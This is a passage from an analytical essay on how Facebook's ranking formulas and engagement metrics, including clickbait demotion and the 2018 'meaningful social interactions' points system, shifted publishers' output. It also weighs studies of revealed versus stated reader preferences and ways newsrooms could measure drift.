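Other publishers gained. Poynter (2014) reported that Facebook's monthly referrals to Mental Floss, a magazine of trivia and history, rose from 1.9 million in November to 3.7 million in December. BuzzFeed's audience also grew. Its CEO, Jonah Peretti, said in Business Insider's *Buzzfeed CEO* (2014) that social networks, like cable companies, wanted publishers to invest in good original material, and that BuzzFeed's interests were therefore "very aligned" with theirs.

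### Two ways to detect clickbait

In August 2014 Facebook began to lower the ranking of links that attracted clicks but seemed to disappoint readers. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, reported a survey in which, 80 percent of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. Facebook identified the disappointing links from users' behavior rather than from the headlines themselves. It measured whether people who clicked on a link spent time away or came straight back, and it treated a link as suspect if many people clicked on it but few liked, commented on or shared it.

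Both signals could penalize honest work. A reader looking for a football score may find it in five seconds and leave satisfied. Digiday warned that the change might hurt publishers that delivered news efficiently. An article about an embarrassing illness could help everyone who opened it and still get few likes.

Upworthy's chief executive, Eli Pariser, responded by shifting the site toward "Facebook's focus on engaged time," according to Caplan and boyd. They link this shift to the August 2014 measure and to a 46 percent loss of traffic, but the loss came before the measure, since Business Insider had reported it in February. Even so, a publisher with its own mission changed its standard of success to match Facebook's.

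Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) acknowledged in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that many Pages were still using clickbait. This time Facebook examined the wording of headlines. Its staff classified tens of thousands as clickbait, based on whether they withheld information readers needed to understand the subject or exaggerated the article's contents. Software then identified phrases common in those headlines and rare in others, much as an email filter learns to recognize spam. Facebook gave a lower ranking to all links from Pages and websites that consistently used such headlines, and lifted the penalty if they stopped.

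The 2016 method would not classify a football score as clickbait just because readers finished it quickly, but it could miss a headline that withheld the main fact in unfamiliar words. Because the method penalized the whole site, cleaning up a few headlines would not restore a publisher's reach, so publishers had a reason to change their house style.

Upworthy hired more writers to do original reporting, and a new editorial chief, Amy O'Leary, challenged exaggerated headlines. If a writer promised that a story would make readers cry, O'Leary asked whether the writer had cried. Upworthy also made videos for Facebook. By 2017, visits to its site had become a poor measure of its audience. The site still had only about 20 million visitors a month, but Upworthy told NPR that its videos and articles reached about 200 million people a month through the News Feed.

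### The points formula of 2018

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), favoring posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as a way to improve users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. But Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook also feared losing users, because people were commenting and posting less. Neither motive was a desire for angrier news, which supports the premise that nobody aimed at that result (P4), at least when the formula began.

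Internal notes described by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, set out these weights for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, such as "angry" or "haha" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for events. They report 5 points for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A photo or video could also make a message or reshare significant.

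Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. It multiplied them by 0.5 if they belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. In simplified form, a post's score for one user is

score = the sum, over all interactions, of (predicted probability × points × closeness).

A five-word comment from an angry stranger was worth 9 points (30 × 0.3), while a like from a close friend was worth 1, assuming friends' likes counted in full. The weights did not distinguish kind comments from insults.

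The weights came from surveys and experiments that Facebook completed in little more than a month. It asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the form the interaction took, and many placed little value on reshares of their posts. In the experiments, Facebook gave some posts extra likes or comments and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights thus depended partly on what would make people post more, not only on what they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of the posts and comments.

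The 2018 BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" shows how the formula treated an argument. The post, which Peretti mentioned in an email to Facebook that fall, received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The reported counts do not include how long the comments were or how well people knew each other, so the total depends on assumptions about both. The table leaves out likes and other reactions.

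| Assumptions | Total points |
|---|---|
| All comments significant, no text added to shares, everyone counted as friends | 545,000 |
| The same, but every share has enough text to be significant | 870,000 |
| All comments significant, no text added to shares, everyone a stranger | 163,500 |
| The same, but half the comments too short to earn any points | 91,500 |

In the top row, comments contribute 16,000 × 30 = 480,000 points and shares contribute 13,000 × 5 = 65,000. A post that people only liked would need 545,000 likes to match that total. That number would be the same if all the interactions were between strangers, because the multiplier applies to both posts. These totals count actual interactions, whereas the ranking used predictions for each user. But a publisher who saw the totals could easily guess what Facebook would favor next.

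In 2018 the formula increased interactions and the number of daily Facebook users, but by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that maximizing MSI no longer increased visits. Facebook revised the weights several times, reducing the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and one-character comments.

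### Who gained and lost in 2018

Facebook warned in its announcement that Pages could lose reach, especially if people rarely commented on or reacted to their posts. The effects varied widely. The table combines Comscore data from Hagey and Horwitz with results from Gruen and Townes's *Facebook Friends?* and EzyInsights' *Facebook News Feed changes in Germany* (2018). *Facebook Friends?* studied eight American nonprofit newsrooms.

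| Publisher | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| BuzzFeed | All traffic, first half of 2018 against the previous six months | −13 percent |
| ABC News | The same | −12 percent |
| Breitbart | The same | −46 percent |
| Topix, known for local forums | The same | −53 percent |
| LittleThings, a feel-good site for women | Unpaid traffic from Facebook | −75 percent |
| Three nonprofit newsrooms | Users from Facebook, three months before and after | About −30 percent each |
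| Two nonprofit newsrooms | The same | About −10 percent each |
| Three nonprofit newsrooms | The same | About +2, +10 and +54 percent |
| German news pages, on average | Engagement on Facebook over six months | −8 percent |

LittleThings closed at the end of February and gave the ranking change as the main reason. Slate reported in June that Facebook was sending it less than a fifth as many readers as about a year earlier. But Slate's referrals had been falling since January 2017, so the ranking change can explain only part of its loss. In Germany, viral and tabloid pages suffered most, while the broadcaster tagesschau and the news site Spiegel Online gained engagement.

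Gruen and Townes speculate that the nonprofits lost less than large commercial publishers because readers, rather than the newsrooms' own Pages, may have posted many of the links to their stories. The new formula could favor a link shared by a friend while demoting the same link posted by a publisher. Eight newsrooms are too few to test this explanation. The nonprofit that gained 54 percent was also growing strongly from other sources, so Facebook may have had little to do with its success.

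### Parties and publishers change their posts

The clearest account of a deliberate change comes from political parties. A Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new formula. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents attracted the most engagement. They claimed to avoid such attacks but admitted that "you use what works," according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

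The reward would not have had to be very strong. In the earlier model of writers who copy the winners of each round, a post with negative words beat one without them 54.5 percent of the time. A team that started with 50 percent negative posts would reach 80 percent after about 15 rounds. A party that posts several times a day could complete that many rounds in weeks.

These accounts are still self-reports. A political party has reason to blame Facebook for its own harshness, and the Polish figure is an estimate by people who wrote the posts. One security firm found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and social issues rose by 43 percent in 15 months, but that period began with clashes during the crisis over Catalan independence, so the increase cannot be attributed to the formula alone.

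Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers, who had similar incentives, were also turning toward outrage. Peretti, who in 2014 had thought BuzzFeed's interests aligned with the platforms', now complained of pressure on his staff "to make bad content or underperform." His complaint is direct testimony that engagement steered decisions (P2). It is weaker evidence that BuzzFeed's work became worse (P3), since staff can feel such pressure and resist it. BuzzFeed also had a commercial interest in persuading Facebook to change the formula.

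### Facebook turns away from news, 2021 to 2025

In February 2021 Facebook began testing ways to show less political content, and in 2022 it extended them worldwide. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 40 national American news organizations. The study uses 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion user reactions from January 2016 to February 13, 2025, and compares the news organizations' pages with 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

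Average reactions to a news post on Facebook fell by 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, though news organizations did not post less. Over the same period, Facebook's reach moved from news to other content and reactions to other pages rose by 78 percent, so a general loss of interest in the platform can't explain the fall.

The 78 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the loss because its starting period included the 2020 presidential election, and elections attract attention to news. Average reactions per post fell from 2,397 in that period to 520 between June 2023 and April 2024. Measured from the quieter period before the election, when posts averaged 1,551 reactions, the drop is still about 66 percent.

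The researchers also used a statistical method that finds dates when a series changes its level or trend. Two sharp drops in reactions stood out, from 1,793 to 1,185 in spring 2022 and from 845 to 520 in summer 2023. Both occurred close to the time of announced reductions in political content or news. The estimated date of the 2022 drop is April 11, six weeks before Facebook announced that it was extending the policy to more users. A gradual introduction could explain the gap, but the match is still inexact.

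People see many posts without reacting to them, so reactions are an imperfect measure of reach. Total audiences for some of the same outlets' websites held fairly steady, according to Comscore. Large national organizations that lost visibility on Facebook therefore did not lose a similar share of their readers. Smaller sites with fewer other sources of traffic could have fared worse.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop demoting civic content. Average reactions to a news post rose from 633 to 1,193, but only outlets rated low or medium for reliability gained. If that pattern lasted, publishers would again have less to gain from careful reporting. However, the estimated turning point in reactions was December 9, a month before the announcement, and the data end only five weeks after the announcement. Donald Trump's return to office was also drawing attention to politics, so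 the ranking change may not have caused all of the recovery.

Facebook did not become a dependable source of readers again. Its referrals had halved by May 2024, and its shift toward creators' video in April 2026 hurt Digitalbox badly. BuzzFeed sold control to Byron Allen for $120 million, a deal Digiday called another turning point in the collapse of the "platform-era media business model." By 2026, publishers that still depended on Facebook were less at risk from a formula that rewarded the wrong kind of news than from one that left little room for any news.

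### How shared dependence made publishers alike

Caplan and boyd explain the effect on the industry with the sociological theory of isomorphism, which predicts that organizations in the same situation will become more similar, especially when they all depend on one powerful organization. Facebook put direct pressure on publishers by changing what it ranked highly. Uncertainty about the next change encouraged them to copy whoever seemed to be succeeding. The New York Times's Innovation Report, for example, examined how BuzzFeed used audience data. Journalists' training and careers also changed as employers came to expect skill with social media and data.

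Analytics companies helped spread the same habits. Several used data supplied by Facebook to tell newsrooms what was doing well there, and Facebook bought one of them, CrowdTangle, in 2016. Newsrooms could follow the ranking formula without understanding it, by copying posts that were already popular.

Drift can be harder to detect when every newsroom responds to the same ranking formula, because they may all become more sensational together. An editor who compares the site with its rivals will then find nothing unusual, whereas a newsroom that drifted alone would stand out. The mistakes of newsrooms acting separately also tend to differ and partly cancel out across the press as a whole, but those caused by a shared formula do not.

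Caplan and boyd illustrate the theory with examples but do not measure whether publishers' work became more similar. They also note that not every news organization responded to Facebook's changes, but leave open why. Funding is a plausible reason. The nonprofit newsrooms that Gruen and Townes studied depended less directly on traffic for income, so they had less reason to follow each change.

### Did publishers adapt, or did reach move?

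A feed can become angrier even if no publisher changes anything. Suppose that 20 percent of one publisher's posts are negative and 80 percent of another's. If the calmer publisher has 70 percent of the reach, users see

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 percent negative posts.

If a new formula reverses the two publishers' shares of reach, the figure becomes 62 percent, even though both are posting the same material as before. Neither has drifted from its goal, but an observer who studied only the feed could easily conclude that both had.

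Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Mental Floss gained readers as Upworthy lost them, tagesschau gained as viral pages declined, and after 2021 attention went to shops and sports leagues. All of this could have happened without any change in editorial judgment. To show that publishers adapted, researchers need to follow the same publisher over time and estimate what it would have published without Facebook.

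Two studies use printed newspapers for this purpose. A paper's print edition covers many of the same events as its Facebook posts and shares many of the same editors, but Facebook doesn't rank it, so it is a rough version of the base policy that the Upworthy archive lacks.

Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared German newspapers' posts with their print editions around Facebook's ranking changes of December 2013 and August 2014. The newspapers responded by posting about 30 percent more substantive political news. Their posts also covered a wider range of political viewpoints, mainly because they gave more space to the Left Party, which they had previously neglected. These were improvements by the usual standards of journalism, so following Facebook's formula did not always take a newsroom further from its goal.

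*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) studied the opposite situation, in which Facebook reduced the reward for political posts. Shen matched print and online headlines for the same articles in major American newspapers and scored their political slant by comparing their phrases with those used by Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Online headlines were generally more slanted than print ones, but the gap narrowed after Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had reduced political content. For each point of slant in the print headline, the gap was 0.71 points before the announcement and 0.41 points in the three weeks after it.

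The papers changed the wording of their posts but posted as often as before. Shen argues that rewriting a headline for Facebook takes effort, and editors had less reason to make that effort once Facebook showed political posts to fewer people. Views per post fell by about 27 percent, but the share of viewers who engaged with a post hardly changed, so readers' tastes do not seem to have caused the change in wording.

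The measure of slant is crude, though. In one of Shen's examples, The New York Times referred to a plan to repeal the "Affordable Care Act" online and to "dismantling the Care Act" in print. The online headline received a strongly left-leaning score and the print headline a neutral one, but many readers would hardly notice a political difference between them. The emotional tone of headlines did not change detectably, so the study provides little evidence about outrage. The effect was also smaller, about 31 percent, when measured over four weeks instead of three.

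Shen also estimates that changes to the ranking could remove about 90 percent of the extra slant in online headlines. The estimate comes from a model in which newspapers add slant only to gain views and engagement. But an editor might also slant an online headline because the site's readers are younger or further to the left than print readers, and the model would wrongly attribute some of that slant to Facebook.

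## Whether readers got what they wanted

Publishers accused of chasing clicks can reply that nobody forced readers to click. By this argument, if people opened the stories they valued most, then dashboards, headline tests and ranked feeds helped newsrooms serve them, and the only losers were editors used to deciding for everyone else.

- **O1.** Readers chose freely which stories to open.
- **O2.** A free choice shows what a reader values.
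- **O3.** A newsroom serves the public by giving readers what they value.

If all three are true, a newsroom that wanted to serve the public had no goal distinct from engagement, so P1 fails. P3 fails too, because rising engagement would have moved the newsroom's work toward its goal.

O1 is close to true. Nobody had to click, but readers could choose only among the stories a site or feed showed them, and when a headline withheld the main fact, they chose without knowing what they would get. O2 is the assumption of revealed preference, that what people do shows what they want. A competing idea is considered preference, which is what someone would choose after reflection and with the relevant facts. Researchers cannot observe considered preferences directly, so they usually ask people what they want and call the answers stated preferences.

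### Editors' choices and readers' choices

The history behind the defense is sound. As Boczkowski explains in *The Divergent Online News Preferences of Journalists and Readers*, advertisers once had to go through the leading news organizations to reach the public, so journalists could afford to publish "edifying" news with limited appeal. Competition on the web removed that protection, and journalists could see from click counts how far their tastes differed from their readers'.

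*A Junk News Diet* (Boczkowski and Mitchelstein, 2013) examined more than 50,000 stories from 20 leading sites in seven countries. Public affairs, such as politics, business and international news, made up 55 percent of the stories that journalists featured most prominently but only 37 percent of those that readers viewed most. The gap was about as large at conservative sites as at liberal ones.

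Prominent stories attract readers, and editors may promote stories they expect to be popular, so the two lists influence each other. To get around this, Boczkowski and a colleague repeated the comparison at four American sites after removing the stories that were on both lists. The gap grew by an average of 19 percentage points, but this isn't stronger evidence that tastes differ, because removing shared stories widens a gap by arithmetic alone. Suppose six of the journalists' top ten stories and four of the readers' concern public affairs, a gap of 20 points. If the lists share five stories, removing them leaves the same difference of two stories, but out of five instead of ten, so the gap becomes 40 points.

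The gap was also smaller in election years. *An Occasionally Informed Public Misses Too Much* (2013), by the same researchers, covers six American sites. In the last two weeks of the 2008 presidential campaign, the two lists differed by 8 percent in how much public affairs news they contained. The difference was 50 percent in the same weeks of 2009, 23 percent during the 2010 midterms, 51 percent in 2011 and 10 percent in 2012. The researchers connect this to the sociologist Michael Schudson's idea of the "monitorial" citizen, who scans the news for important developments and pays close attention only when something requires it.

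They found the pattern worrying, but the newsletter writer deepweave (2014), in *The News Gap*, thinks readers are behaving sensibly. Following public affairs takes effort and is often upsetting, so people do more of it when being well informed matters, while newsrooms fail to adapt. The same clicks fit both interpretations, and choosing between them would require knowing what readers thought of the stories they opened.

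### Four things a click might reveal

A click could be evidence of at least four things, which arise at different times. One example is a click on a story about an actor whose name the reader half remembers.

| What a click might reveal | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Before opening the story | The reader wants to know who the actor is |
| Enjoyment | While reading | The story is funny |
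| Satisfaction | Just after reading | The reader is glad to have spent five minutes on it |
| Considered judgment | On reflection | The reader would choose to see more stories like it |

Readers click before they have read the story, so a click is direct evidence only that they were curious or had some other reason to open it. It is evidence of their satisfaction or considered judgment only if the headline lets them predict what they will think of the story afterward. Satisfaction and considered judgment can also differ, since someone may be satisfied with each of 20 celebrity stories and still think that 20 were too many.

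Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer (2018), in *What clicks actually mean*, studied how 56 people browsed the news and identified 30 considerations that led them to click or not. Some clicked on stories that irritated them, such as one about an anti-gay law in Uganda, according to the American Press Institute's *Why we click on news stories*. Others skipped stories on subjects that interested them because the headline told them enough, the story seemed to need background knowledge, or they were short of time.

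These reasons for not clicking also affect the gap between editors and readers. A headline that gives the result of a budget vote may inform people who never open the article, and the site will record no interest from them. If public affairs headlines tend to be more complete than celebrity headlines, most-viewed lists will understate how much readers care about public affairs.

Boczkowski and Mitchelstein's *The news gap* (2013) distinguishes between clicking on what is interesting, emailing what is bizarre or useful, and commenting on what is controversial. A newsroom that adds clicks, shares and comments into one score loses these distinctions.

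### How a longer visit can be worth less

O2 can fail even if a publisher wants only to please its readers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a publisher to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

In their model, each person has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item at hand, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. Four quantities determine what happens during a visit to a site:

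- v is the average value of an item to a reader who is still interested.
- W is the value of what the reader could otherwise have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reader is still interested in more.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the reader into opening the next one without thinking.

The reader's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these is worth v − W after subtracting the cost in time. Then the reader would like to leave, but temptation adds another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reader and cost W each. Therefore

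items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reader's reflective side decides whether to visit at all. It can foresee the wasted time, so the reader stays away if the expected value of a visit is negative.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and a site makes its stories more tempting without making them better.

| Temptation (p) | Items per visit | Value per visit |
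|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the reader stays away) | 0 |

Engagement triples while the value of a visit falls to nothing, and then the reader abruptly quits. Until then, the site's figures look like success. The site could also have reached five items per visit by holding readers' interest for longer. With q = 0.8 and no temptation, a visit still averages five items but is worth 10 to the reader instead of 1, so the two cases can't be told apart by visit length alone.

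If more tempting stories are also somewhat better, so that v = 3 + p, the value of a visit rises slightly as p increases, from 4 to about 4.17 at p = 0.29, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.85. Items per visit rise throughout. An editor who livens up dull headlines may therefore help readers at first and later harm them by doing more of the same.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value if no item is very tempting and all items are about equally valuable. A general news site is unlikely to meet the second condition, since it may publish a long investigation next to a picture of a cat. They also show that engagement can be misleading even when nothing is tempting, if items hold people's interest for longer but give them less each time. For example, someone following a trial might open four partial updates when one full report would have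 been enough.

The model fits an endless feed better than a homepage, where readers have to pick each story. It also rests on the assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. A defender of clicks could argue that people who ask for foreign news and then read gossip actually prefer gossip and are embarrassed to say so. The model cannot settle that dispute. To find out how often temptation outweighs value in practice, researchers have to measure both engagement and judgment in the same people.

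### Comparing engagement with people's own ratings

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking, which predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The recent tweets serve as a rough base policy, because they show what people would have seen without the ranking.

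Participants rated the tweets that the ranking selected slightly higher than recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political selections 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets. The political tweets it selected were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the ranking increased hostility toward the other political side. Experiments inside Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though participants in this study rated its political selections lower. The difference in ratings was small, however, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

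The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. A newsroom that replaced clicks with reader ratings might therefore publish calmer political news without making it any fairer. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, though, the simulation may have had few civil tweets from opponents to include.

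Newer studies have also found a gap between what people do and what they say they want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to react to eight posts. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. Of the 38 people who passed the initial checks, 34 reacted to low-quality news but then gave it at most one coin. The 20 people the researchers interviewed gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. The researchers chose not to interview the four people without a gap, so the results from these 20 cannot show how common the gap is. Part of the gap may also be due to the different posts used in the two tasks.

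In the interviews, participants arranged a feed for an imaginary user. Four ordered it much as an engagement ranking would. Two of them reasoned like a company that wants to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable, so they picked eye-catching posts. Neither their clicks nor their own selections would have given these two the reliable news they wanted on reflection.

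*More of the Same?* (Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, 2025) tested personalized news on 166 people. Two days after a first session, one group received mostly articles resembling those they had saved, and the other mostly unfamiliar ones. Closer matching seemed to keep up the number of clicks, though the evidence was borderline. It did not make people more satisfied with their choices, but the study measured satisfaction by asking whether they liked the articles they had picked and looked forward to reading them, which is closer to curiosity than to satisfaction after reading.

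What people say they want also depends on how researchers ask. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who had described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline by 48 to 29 percent. Among people who had filled in a structured form instead, the split was 33 to 28 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So when readers' clicks don't match their survey answers, the cause may be the questionnaire.

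### Clickbait, trust and belief

In *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to read clickbait or traditional headlines and found no detectable effect on trust in the media, political polarization or how much people remembered. They recruited one sample through Facebook advertisements aimed at people who like clickbait and another from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. If clickbait regularly disappointed readers, one would expect them to trust the media less or learn less.

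This is good evidence against the claim that clickbait headlines do readers immediate harm. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, and it doesn't cover stories that a newsroom never wrote because its staff were busy with clickbait. Two online experiments in *Aggregation, clickbait and their effect on perceptions of journalistic credibility and quality* suggest, however, that such headlines may make articles seem less credible. In an Australian study described in AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026), 55 adults submitted 1,564 pieces of online content and identified 322 as false, misleading or untrustworthy. Clickbait-style headlines from mainstream outlets were among the most common sources. But the researchers had asked people to look for misleading content, so the figures do not show how often readers ordinarily feel misled.

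*You Won't Believe Our Results But They Might* reports an Italian experiment in which people who preferred clickbait headlines did so because they thought those headlines were more accurate. When offered money for factually correct answers, older and less educated participants became even more likely to choose the clickbait story. These readers chose deliberately, not on an impulse they would later regret, though they may have been mistaken about which sources were accurate.

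What readers engage with therefore matches what they say they want more often than critics of engagement tend to assume. The two agreed slightly for tweets as a whole, and both can favor a reader's own political side. They are most likely to agree when a headline describes its story accurately and the reader doesn't want to read fewer such stories, as with a football score or a storm warning. In these studies, they conflict most clearly over angry political material, which people engage with but say they do not want. Negative words also won clicks at Upworthy, but Upworthy never asked readers whether they were glad they had clicked.

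### Public needs that readers' preferences leave out

Even a perfect measure of considered preference would not make O3 true. Suppose a newspaper reveals contamination in a town's water supply. Two thousand people read the article, the town repairs its pipes, and 50,000 people drink cleaner water. Most of the benefit goes to people who never read the article, so neither clicks nor reader surveys would record it. The monitorial citizen also depends on such work, because reporters have to watch the water company in the years when nobody else is.

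An editor can easily say that the public needs a story, but it is hard to check whether that is true. Boczkowski and Mitchelstein classified stories by subject, so a story about a party primary counts as public affairs even if readers learn nothing from it. Without some test of what the public needs, editors could be using "public need" to describe their own taste.

A large experiment shows how difficult such a test can be. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. For one group, the extension added stories from 95 credible news organizations, matched to each person's interests, until news made up as much as 15 percent of the feed. The designers intended the added stories to increase knowledge of the news, but they found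 no significant effect. Hostility between political camps fell slightly, by 0.044 standard deviations, and people's reported experience on the platforms worsened somewhat, by 0.068 standard deviations.

An editor who had called for more news to inform the public would thus have been wrong about that benefit, but the change did make users a little less hostile to their opponents. A newsroom that judged the change by users' reported experience would still have rejected it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which may have hidden larger effects.

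The same experiment weakens the idea that newsrooms must choose between engagement and other goals. Across the five alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The changes were small, and the increase on X suggests that its ordinary ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there.

P1 still holds for newsrooms that had a civic goal, because the value of watchdog reporting does not depend on how many people want to read it. It also holds for newsrooms that aimed only to give readers what they would prefer on reflection, since that can differ from what they click on. It remains doubtful for Upworthy, whose staff may have believed that whatever spread was important. However, editors who rely on a civic goal need to say what would show that they had met it.

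The defense does not refute P3 either, but it makes P3 harder to establish. Critics cannot treat a popular story as evidence of decline merely because an editor would have chosen another. Most research comparing engagement with people's own ratings also concerns social media feeds, and the effects it finds are small. The Kenyan pay experiment remains better evidence for P3, because its results can be compared with the site's own goal and do not depend on what readers preferred.

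## Measurements that would have shown the gap

Premise P5 is that newsrooms could have measured at the time how far their output had moved from their goal. To detect this drift, a newsroom needs evidence that its proxy metric is rising while an independent measure of its goal is not.

A measure is not "independent" if the proxy is one of its components. Total reading time, for example, equals the number of clicks multiplied by the average time per click, so it can rise just because clicks do. A small survey that finds no improvement may have missed one, so "is not rising" requires data precise enough to rule out any improvement the newsroom would consider worthwhile.

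No single figure captures whether the public is better informed, so a newsroom needs several measures with different weaknesses.

| Measure | Reading that suggests drift | Time to an answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second outcome in a headline test | The headline with the most clicks does not lead to more finished articles or return visits | A day for finishing, a month for returns | Software that follows readers after the click |
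| Holdout given the editor's first-choice headline | Other readers click more but return no more often | Three months to two years | Lost clicks and the upkeep of two versions |
| Survey of randomly chosen readers | Satisfaction stalls or falls while clicks rise | A month | Interrupting readers |
| Blind ratings of headlines | Fewer headlines keep their promise | One or two weeks | Raters' time |
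| Tracking of published language | Features that win clicks spread month after month | Several months | Almost nothing |
| Share of traffic from one source | One source's share keeps growing | Immediate | Almost nothing |
| Regression across past tests | Extra clicks do not bring extra returns | Years, unless the site runs many long tests | Keeping tests running |

### A second outcome inside the same test

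In the A/B test described at the start, 150 of 10,000 visitors clicked on headline A and 190 of another 10,000 clicked on headline B. If 90 of A's readers finished the article but only 84 of B's did, B attracted more clicks without getting more people to read to the end. A difference of six could easily be due to chance, so the newsroom would have to look for the same pattern across many tests.

A headline test should divide the number of people who finished the article by the number who saw the headline, not just by the number who clicked. Random assignment makes the two groups of visitors alike, but the people who click in each group may differ, because a headline about a feud and a headline about a law attract different people to the same article.

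*Stickier News* (Hindman, 2015) cites Chartbeat data showing that fewer than 10 percent of readers scroll to the end of a typical news article. An average test arm at Upworthy, with about 54 clicks, would have produced perhaps five finishers. More readers reach the halfway point, so that measure is easier to compare between arms. Both measures can mislead, because a reader who finds the answer in the second paragraph may leave well informed.

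A newsroom with an email newsletter can count how many people unsubscribe after each version of a subject line. The test takes only a few days but requires a long mailing list. If 0.20 percent of subscribers normally leave after a mailing (an invented figure), detecting a rise to 0.25 percent with 80 percent power takes about 141,000 subscribers per version. The count also misses the many disappointed readers who stop opening the emails without unsubscribing.

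Return visits are closer to what a newsroom wants to know. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (2017) cites a study by two marketing companies, which suggested that clickbait can raise engagement temporarily, but that readers come back only if the article delivers what its headline promises.

Upworthy's surviving test records contain only impressions and clicks. Matias and colleagues report that the archive also includes daily site-wide figures for viewers, new viewers and session length. Upworthy could therefore have tracked the share of returning viewers. But one very popular article would have lowered that share by bringing in newcomers, even if no regular reader had left, and only a randomized comparison avoids this problem.

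### How many readers a test of return visits needs

Suppose 20 percent of readers normally return within 30 days, and a newsroom wants to know whether a kind of headline lowers this to 19 percent. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference:

n = (z + 0.84)² × 2ω / τ².

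Here z is 1.96 for the usual 5 percent significance level, τ is the difference to detect (0.01), and ω is the variance of a single reader's outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 0.2, ω is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Therefore

n = 2.8² × 0.32 / 0.01² ≈ 25,000 readers per arm.

This is about seven times Upworthy's average arm of 3,600. A single test of average size would have had only about a 19 percent chance of detecting the fall in return rates. Upworthy would have had to pool at least seven tests that made the same comparison, such as a click-winning headline against a plain one, and average the differences.

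Seven tests would be enough only if the headline affected everyone who saw it. At Upworthy, about 1.5 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it. If a misleading headline cut the return rate from 20 to 15 percent among clickers and had no effect on anyone else, the return rate among everyone who saw it would fall by less than 0.08 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 4.3 million readers per version, or 1,200 average tests. Upworthy ran about that many in a month, but many of the tests would have included the same people, so it would have needed more than 1,200.

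Data on return visits also arrive too late to help choose a headline. Yahoo tested headlines on its front page during the first hour after publication, according to *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019), and even that hour accounted for as much as 24 percent of all impressions. A newsroom could keep choosing headlines by clicks and use return visits every few months to check whether this was working.

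### Checking the sizes of the groups

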